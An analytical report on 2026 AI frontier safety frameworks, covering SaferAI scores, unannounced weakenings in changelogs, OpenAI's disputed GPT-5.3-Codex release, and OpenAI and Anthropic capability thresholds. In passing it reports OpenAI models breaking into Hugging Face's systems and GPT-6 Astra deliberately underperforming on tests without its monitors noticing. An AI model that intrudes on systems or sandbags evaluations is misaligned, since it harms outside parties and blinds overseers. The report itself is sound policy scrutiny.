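| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, fourth version, July 2026 | Capability tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control and manipulation | Safeguards, with a legal duty under SB 53 to comply with the document | Changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts |
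| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research; none for cyberattacks | Additional safeguards, as a voluntary commitment | Partly: 28 of 86 changes identified in version 3.0 |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Critical capability levels; the cyber level names no test or score | Safeguards largely at Google's discretion | Better than most: 14 of 27 changes identified in version 3.1 |
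| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, 2026 | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario; no fixed tests | Release only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Partly: 27 of 81 changes identified |
| xAI, framework of 2025, revised June 2026 | Harm above 100 deaths or $1 billion, with benchmarks; draft capability thresholds removed | Possible temporary shutdown, at xAI's discretion | No: 44 changes in June 2026 and no account of them |
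| Microsoft, framework of 2026 | Capability thresholds | New tests with safeguards in place | Barely: 3 of 21 changes identified |
| Amazon, framework of 2025 | Capability thresholds | New tests, and release if safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risk | No numbered revision so far |

These companies had all written down some criterion before they tested their 2026 models, because their frameworks already existed. Most had described a dangerous ability or outcome, but the choice of which test to run, under what conditions and with what cut-off, remained mostly open. OpenAI's framework, the subject of the next section, has the same general design.

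### How the frameworks scored

The most thorough comparison comes from Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%. One of two researchers gave each initial score, two others checked it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

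Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The results on acceptable risk were among the worst. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm. Meta scored highest on this part, with 22%, because it at least described the outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what chance of such harm it would accept. No company documented how it decided what risk to accept, and almost none sought advice or public input on that decision.

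Companies scored somewhat better on capability thresholds described in words, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each earning 50%. But eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift counted as meaningful.

The frameworks' standards for safeguards were even vaguer. No framework scored more than 10% for setting a measurable standard, such as a promise that attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden answers would succeed less than 1% of the time. Every framework in the table allows a developer to release a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough, so a company that has not defined "good enough" can decide what that means after testing.

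The researchers disclosed that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. They measured whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold set far too high. They also deliberately chose a demanding benchmark based on industries such as aviation, which had decades of accidents to learn from. A score of 34% means that a framework falls well short of what those industries would expect, not that Anthropic broke any law.

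Anthropic's score is based on the May 2025 version of its voluntary policy, which the researchers considered more comprehensive than its new compliance framework. For legal purposes, the compliance framework is the relevant document. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all revised the texts that were scored or compared in 2025, so the ranking is already partly out of date.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks for advanced AI, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, "typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds". It adds that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because the frameworks are new and little information about them is public.

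None of the three instruments requires a numerical limit on risk, so omitting one is not a breach. More seriously, most frameworks also lack an easier substitute, a threshold score on a specified test. A developer that can't estimate the yearly chance of a biological attack can still write down which score on a virology test would make it add safeguards.

Anthropic and Meta have both given reasons that would serve as a reply. Anthropic said, as described earlier, that capability levels set in advance had proved ambiguous once models came close to them. Meta says that tests go out of date. Both points are true and are good reasons not to keep the same cut-off for years, but neither explains why a developer could not choose a new test and cut-off for each model before seeing any of that model's results.

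### Changes that nobody announces

A criterion also loses force if the developer can change it without anyone noticing. Zhu examined eight revisions for which the developer had published some account of the changes. In these accounts, developers failed to identify 64% of the 392 material changes. For about half of those, they mentioned the general subject but not what changed or in which direction. They did not mention the rest, 30% of all material changes, at all.

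If the hypothetical developer raised its cut-off from 60% to 75% and wrote in its changelog that it had "updated the biology thresholds", Zhu would count the entry as a partial announcement. The entry would probably also satisfy the EU Code, which calls for an explanation of how and why a framework changed. It would satisfy SB 53 if the developer added a justification.

Developers weakened their commitments more often than they strengthened them. Across twelve revisions, including four by xAI, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that companies were hiding anything. The staff who write changelogs may simply be more likely to mention additions they are proud of.

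Zhu was the only human to classify the changes. AI models from Anthropic did the first pass and the reliability checks, and they often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial. The broader pattern held when different models classified the changes. So far, there is little sign that SB 53 has helped. The unidentified share was 60% in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

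Zhu proposes that the law require either a list of every material change, stating whether each makes the policy stricter or looser, or a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for version 3.0, the largest revision. The practice is evidently feasible, and it would let readers see immediately if a cut-off had moved.

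### What a compliant framework could look like

METR's example framework for the EU Code, updated in November 2025, shows how a developer could close some of these gaps. Its first cyber tier is based on hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours, and its second on challenges that take 40 hours. At the first tier, a developer must check customers' identities before giving them access to advanced hacking abilities. At the second, it must limit those abilities to closely vetted users and, before development starts, tell government cybersecurity agencies what it expects the model to be able to do.

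Biology is harder because there is no agreed test of whether a novice could really make a weapon. METR instead compares new models with existing ones. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each concluded that their model might give dangerous help with biological weapons, and added safeguards as a precaution. In METR's example, a new model that performs about as well as those three on biology tests is presumed to be in the same tier.

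This approach suits the developer with the 63% score fairly well. If the three older models had scored around 60% on the same virology test, the developer's model would be in the tier, and choosing a new threshold would not remove it. The developer would have to produce evidence against the presumption, such as a laboratory study of what novices can do with the model's help. A developer should still state which tests count and how close the scores must be, because METR's wording specifies neither.

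The example also requires the developer to verify, before releasing a model in the biological tier, that thousands of hours of attempts have failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the protections on any question. This safeguard standard is less exact than a 1% limit on successful attacks, but an outside team could check it, and it specifies part of the second criterion that most published frameworks leave vague.

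Even METR found it necessary to raise a threshold. In August 2025, its tier for automating AI research began with machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. Three months later, METR had raised that minimum to 40 hours and also raised the required level of security against theft. METR had no model of its own to release, so it had no commercial reason to prefer the higher figure. A company that made the same change the week after its model completed its first eight-hour project would need to justify it much more thoroughly.

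METR does not present the document as a recommendation and warns that its safeguards may be insufficient. The August version lists considerations for the final decision on acceptable risk, including test results, the likely scale of harm and safety margins, but gives no formula for combining them. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, with a note that a developer should define a measurable one.

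## OpenAI's disputed release and its Frontier Governance Framework, February to May 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused the company of breaking the law by leaving out a safeguard that its own published framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute depended on the meaning of one sentence. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the case could become the first test of the statute.

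### A "High" rating and what it required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

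OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of hacking ability. They use professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and, in a test called Cyber Range, multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three, and completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. It still treated the model as High because it could not rule out that rating.

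A High rating for cybersecurity has four consequences under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must protect the model against theft, guard against misuse by customers and contribute to better cyberdefence. It also undertakes to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", and this fourth commitment is the disputed one. The framework states it in a single sentence, which refers to Appendix C.2 for details. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to an outside computer.

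OpenAI had monitored its own staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. In the system card, it conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It added in a note that it thought no such safeguards were required. OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a severe attack.

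The Midas Project rejected this explanation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

The disputed sentence concerns internal use, not sale to customers. If OpenAI broke its promise, the breach was letting its own staff use the model widely, which probably began before the public release. That use was not minor, since OpenAI's developers said the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training and diagnose its test results.

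### Two readings of one sentence

OpenAI's best argument relies on the Preparedness Framework's list of the risks that the safeguards address, which is in the column beside the disputed sentence. Only one of those risks involves a model acting against its developer, and its description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the safeguards exist to counter that risk, a model without that capability does not need them. OpenAI also calls the items in the safeguards column "guidelines", and its procedure for choosing safeguards starts with the plausible ways harm could occur in a particular deployment.

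But the condition appears only in the description of the risk, not in the requirement. Two other passages support the stricter reading. Appendix C.2, which the disputed sentence refers to, lists several ways to show that safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including showing that the model can't act autonomously. That option would be pointless if the requirement never applied to such models. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity sentence would largely repeat that passage.

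Outsiders had read the sentence strictly before the dispute began. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it added "probably". After the release, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, agreed and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework.

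The strict reading is better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. No court has decided whether to interpret a framework under SB 53 as its developer intended or as an ordinary reader would understand it. The ordinary reader's understanding suits a transparency law much better, because outsiders can't check whether a company followed an intention it never published.

### The missing test for autonomy

Under either reading, OpenAI needed a way to measure GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. On the strict reading, it could have met the requirement by showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while on OpenAI's own reading the requirement did not apply to a model that lacked it.

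OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. A company spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in these proxy tests and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The system card contains evidence on both sides. Irregular, a security company, gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and the model solved none of them. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model may well have fallen short of the framework's demanding definition, which includes deceiving people where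 an attack requires it, but nobody could establish whether it had without a cut-off score.

Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had failed even on its own reading, because a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability should assume that the model has it. OpenAI had followed that principle for cybersecurity but not for autonomy. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the charge of illegality is weaker, because the Preparedness Framework has no High level for autonomy and does not require OpenAI to assume that a model has dangerous autonomy when it cannot rule that out. However, OpenAI had promised in April 2025 to develop rigorous evaluations for autonomy, and it still needed them ten months later.

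The case shows how a developer can benefit from an unclear criterion without amending it. OpenAI published its preferred interpretation on the day of the release, when it already knew that the model was High. It may have intended that meaning all along, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the sentence before testing the model. Even an amendment just before release would have put it in a stronger legal position, since SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks and publish the change within 30 days.

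### No ruling on the February complaint

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model is released. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, and Mowshowitz doubted that fines of this size would justify delaying the release by even a day.

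Mowshowitz also noted that the law would, awkwardly, punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being open about not meeting it. A company that had promised less, or published a shorter system card, would have attracted no complaint.

California later took action against OpenAI over other events. In September, it served a subpoena as part of an investigation into a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, it sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

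### Which framework applied from January to May

The Midas Project's accusation depends on the Preparedness Framework being the one that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and it almost certainly was. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly named its SB 53 framework before 28 May. But when the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, OpenAI disputed its meaning and not its legal status. SB 53 had also required a published framework since 1 January, so if the Preparedness Framework did not count, OpenAI had apparently published none, which would be a clearer breach than the one alleged.

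On 28 May OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal obligations. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the company must have under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had divided its commitments in much the same way five months earlier. For both companies, promises that appear only in the older document are now harder to enforce.

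The new framework omits the disputed sentence, so the Midas Project could not cite that promise if OpenAI released an identical model under the new rules. It also omits a more important commitment, the Preparedness Framework's requirement that OpenAI "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework repeats the Critical threshold for cyberattacks almost word for word, as Tier 3, but does not require OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches it.

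If the Preparedness Framework had been OpenAI's SB 53 framework, replacing it was surely a material modification, and OpenAI had to publish a justification within 30 days. In its announcement, OpenAI explained the new document's purpose but not why the legally binding text no longer contained these two commitments.

### Three tiers for three risks

OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control.

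| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help no better than public resources, or material help with active operations that use known methods | Substantial help to small organisations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from a general goal, without human help |
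| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help, including to experts | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Help to an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Complex tasks at below expert level; deception only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Long tasks at roughly expert level; reliable evasion of detection in a variety of tests | Better than the best experts at most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

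The biological tier's one real strength is its fixed baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's dangerous model does not raise the baseline. This avoids the "risk creep" that weakens some other companies' criteria.

The tiers fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk less well. OpenAI designed the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework around disasters with thousands of victims. The new framework adopts California's figure of more than 50 deaths, but its second and third biological tiers keep the old wording. A model that makes it somewhat easier for an expert to build a weapon is only in Tier 1, although an expert needs little help to kill more than 50 people.

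The cyber tiers also keep an unclear phrase from the Preparedness Framework. To reach Tier 3 by finding flaws, a model must produce exploits "of all severity levels", and OpenAI doesn't explain whether it must succeed at every level or whether some examples will do. OpenAI copied the phrase into its new framework less than four months after its first dispute over wording. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, the meaning of the phrase in the Preparedness Framework came into question. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought that the models had reached the Critical threshold. The founder of the Midas Project agreed that this was the plain reading, but warned that the phrase might require a more severe kind of exploit, such as one giving control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI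 did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the threshold.

The tiers for loss of control combine skill at long tasks with skill at avoiding detection, without specifying where to place a model that has only one of them. They are also hard to test, since a model that can reliably evade detection may hide that ability from testers. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those related to AI self-improvement. Even there, the Preparedness Framework is more exact, because its Critical threshold includes a sustained fivefold acceleration of AI progress over the pace of 2024, while the new document has no equivalent figure.

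### No tiers for harmful manipulation

OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that safeguards around a model, such as monitoring after release, may address this risk better than tests before release.

This argument has some merit because an influence campaign may involve hundreds of accounts and many harmless-looking messages, a pattern that a company can detect more easily in real use than in a laboratory. But the argument is about which safeguards work best, and a developer that relies on monitoring can still define the level of persuasive ability at which it would need additional safeguards. If it tests nothing before release, it will get its first evidence of danger only after the model has helped to manipulate people.

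The EU Code does not allow this choice, because manipulation is one of the four risks for which Measure 4.1 requires tiers. If the published document were OpenAI's complete EU framework, it would not comply.

OpenAI presents the published framework only as a summary, so the AI Office may hold a longer version that includes the missing tiers for manipulation. This is less likely given what OpenAI states in the summary: it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to assessing manipulation. A company that had already finished the tiers would have little reason to write this. The omission does not matter under SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes manipulation.

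### The five questions

OpenAI has some kind of criterion for three of the four risks. A model may go ahead if the risk remaining after safeguards is within acceptable levels, and the company uses its tiers to help judge this. It is less clear whether anyone else could apply the criterion.

OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" and writes that its biological tiers quantify what a model can do, but none of these tiers includes a test or a score. OpenAI compares its automated test results with performance levels that it has "pre-determined" as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. The framework does not include those levels.

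OpenAI has shown that it can publish a numerical cut-off. Its GPT-5.3-Codex system card reported one of 36.4% for a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. This is a good way to choose a cut-off because it depends on how people perform and not on the model under test. The text of the card gives no comparable figure for the three cyber tests.

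Even a published cut-off would not be enough without a fixed test. OpenAI added four scenarios to Cyber Range for this release. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 of the 11 older scenarios, or 91%, but only 2 of the 4 new ones, lowering its overall score to 80%. The model would have exceeded a cut-off of 85% on the old set but not on the expanded one. OpenAI rated the model High anyway, so there is no sign that it used the change to its advantage, but another developer could.

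The term "pre-determined" is the closest OpenAI comes to promising to set a criterion before testing. It most naturally means that staff choose the levels before they run the tests. But OpenAI does not say on what date or at what stage of development they choose them, and it does not rule out revising a level after seeing results from an early version of the model.

The levels also do not determine the outcome, because OpenAI makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It treats some tests as able to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but not to prove that it has. This is scientifically sensible, but the hypothetical developer could leave its cut-off at 60%, see a score of 63%, and still conclude that the model was not in tier 2. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did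 in February, but it does not promise to do so again.

A model's tier has no fixed consequence, because OpenAI does not call any tier unacceptable or list the safeguards each one requires. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk", but never states what those levels are. On who decides, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the final say on accepting any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, though the board may reverse a decision.

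OpenAI already had this discretion under its older framework. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions that framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The new framework gives OpenAI even more freedom, since the older one at least attached particular safeguards to each threshold.

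The tiers are public, and OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update to the document. That promise does not clearly cover the unpublished levels. If OpenAI raised one of those levels, the AI Office could ask for the old and new figures, but Californians could not learn of the change from the framework.

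## Whether 2026 model reports used criteria stated beforehand

In their 2026 model reports, developers compared their models with capability thresholds that they had published in their frameworks before release. The thresholds were described in words and rarely specified which score would count as reaching them or how good the safeguards then had to be, so the conclusions depended heavily on judgement.

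A cut-off score that first appears in the model report is weaker evidence that the criterion was stated beforehand than one in an earlier document, but it can still serve as an advance criterion for the next model. For example, OpenAI's February card for GPT-5.3-Codex gave a 36.4% cut-off for laboratory troubleshooting, which was then on record for every later model. This works only while the developer keeps the same test, and tests quickly stop being useful. By September, OpenAI had dropped two of its older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored near the maximum.

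### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had made that threshold public in April 2025, long before it tested the model.

In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night", based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI restated the two conditions for the Critical threshold, either of which is sufficient. One concerns working exploits "of all severity levels", and the other concerns new attack strategies carried out from only a high-level goal. Two days later, OpenAI stated in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model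 met the threshold.

GPT-6 Astra was tested both by experts and with automated benchmarks. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel, and built working exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking skill.

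Neither condition in the framework includes a score. If OpenAI had used a cut-off of 60%, the model would have scored well above it on ExploitBench and below it on ExploitGym. A developer that sets a cut-off beforehand but does not specify the test could therefore still decide the outcome afterwards by choosing which test to apply.

The system card does not fully clear up the phrase "of all severity levels", which critics had found ambiguous in July. Its summary of the threshold omits the phrase and refers to new exploits "across many well-protected systems". The kernel exploit at least comes close to what the founder of the Midas Project had suggested the phrase might require, since the kernel is the core of an operating system. OpenAI could also have relied on the second condition alone.

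### Safeguards chosen after the result

OpenAI tightened its safeguards after GPT-6 Astra crossed a published threshold. It had already introduced stricter controls after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Once it thought Astra might be Critical, it also encrypted saved copies of the model and used software to monitor all its work for signs of misalignment. It introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations before staff could use the model, followed by a period of restricted use. According to Android Central, OpenAI limited customers' use of the model to defensive work such as secure code review and blocked it from creating exploits, but planned to give trusted users more access later.

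OpenAI had not published in advance what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate ones. The system card describes a narrower pause, which applied only to internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards and lasted until it did. That is consistent with the framework only if OpenAI had specified the safeguards by the time it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In August, it had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. As far as its published documents show, OpenAI decided how much protection was enough after it knew what the model could do.

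The card also relates to February's dispute over internal use. OpenAI wrote that its framework required safeguards for internal deployment given Astra's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". By citing both factors, OpenAI kept to its February position that a High cyber rating alone does not require these safeguards.

### An outside test of the same threshold

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, later ran a test that closely resembles OpenAI's second condition. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security design that experts had reviewed. The designers planted no way in, so a model had to find an attack path by itself. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The results come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s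 GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating at release | AISI's result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Failed every test |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Completed 11 tests; an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Completed all 12 tests |

These results support OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI had explained that the GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but did not reach the Critical threshold because they could not carry out whole attacks by themselves. AISI's test separated the models at the same point, which suggests that a company can accurately apply a threshold described in words.

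The results also suggest that a company could set a numerical threshold. For example, it could classify a model as Critical if the model completes at least 6 of 12 tests on a network like Zero Energy. Any cut-off from 1 to 11 would have sorted these three models the same way.

OpenAI could not have written this test into its framework in 2025, because AISI had not yet built it. AISI published the results on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the whole test, so it may already be too easy to set a tier above Critical. In that case, a developer would have to name a new test and cut-off for the next generation of models.

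The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes three separate steps. Companies set a cyber threshold, make an "evidence-based" determination of whether a model has reached it, and then decide which safeguards are sufficient. A company that publishes only the threshold therefore leaves the two later decisions open.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the biological tests

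OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with a known threat. It rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company for admitting this "rather than dodging".

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests used to assess High biological capabilities, tests used to assess Critical ones, and "additional informational assessments". This division is useful because a developer with a dozen biology tests and no such division can emphasise whichever ones support the verdict it prefers. The division fully prevents this only if the developer makes it before seeing the results, and readers cannot tell from a card published on the day of release when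 that happened.

Some of the tests are too new to have a sensible cut-off. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. The model can't have memorised the answers, so the test is more informative than an old set of questions. But nobody knows how well a model would have to predict experiments before it could help someone make a weapon. Another exploratory test, by Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could complete alone, using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. Developers have good reason to run such tests before they know how to interpret them, and to keep them separate from the tests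 that decide a rating.

According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and made a small net gain on those for Critical. He doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, because he worried that it might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when researchers were testing it. The findings about GPT-6 Astra came largely from experiments in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, so they are not evidence that either model cheated on its biology tests. They do weaken any argument that relies on a low score, including a decision that the model is below Critical. They don't affect the High rating, which the model already has.

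An outside test led OpenAI to strengthen the model before release. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, received access on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off and found that the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. SecureBio reported this on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every request on that test, and versions with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

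SecureBio's findings led to better safeguards even though OpenAI had published no cut-off for refusals. Comparison with earlier models was enough to show that something had gone wrong. The final result is harder to interpret than the first because by then OpenAI knew which behaviour the test would measure. After repairing a model that failed a test, a developer should ideally retest it with new requests as well as the old ones.

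### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

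In Anthropic's view, a model can therefore give capable attackers significant help and still be below the threshold for new weapons. That may be right, since helping a team of experts work faster is different from replacing expertise the team lacks. But the verdict then depends on how much help is too much, so two biologists who agreed about everything Mythos 5 could do might still disagree about whether it had crossed CB-2.

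Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again with some uncertainty, after tests that included automated tasks and work with human participants. Its newest automated test for CB-2 appears to be an RNA design task that it had introduced publicly in its May card for Claude Opus 4.8, three months before Mythos 5.1 came out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, between the June and September cards, listed an "updated threshold" for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its voluntary policy since its previous risk report. Anthropic disclosed the change before it released Mythos 5.1, which is better than many of the unannounced revisions that Zhu found. But if it made the change after the close call in June, it already knew much about how the next model in the series would perform. The change matters most if Mythos 5 would have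 received different verdicts under the old and new wording. A looser threshold would resemble the hypothetical developer's move from 60% to 75%, while a tighter or clearer one would raise no concern. Developers could show whether a new threshold changes the result by applying both versions to the last model they tested and publishing both verdicts.

Anthropic restricted a model without waiting for it to cross CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, while organisations doing beneficial research must apply for access to Mythos. If Anthropic is wrong about whether the model crosses CB-2, this arrangement reduces the resulting harm, at least from misuse through Fable.

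Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the system cards reflect this. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the November card, which puts biological threats under the policy's evaluations and cyber in a separate chapter. The earlier cards mainly compare models with one another. In June, Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on exploit development but only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that its 5.1 models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests. Such comparisons show how quickly a risk is growing, but to judge whether it is acceptable, a reader would need the cyber tiers in Anthropic's separate compliance framework and a statement of which tier each model had reached.

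### Verdicts by comparison

Anthropic also judged risk by comparing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argues that the model showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The EU Code allows similar reasoning by letting a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

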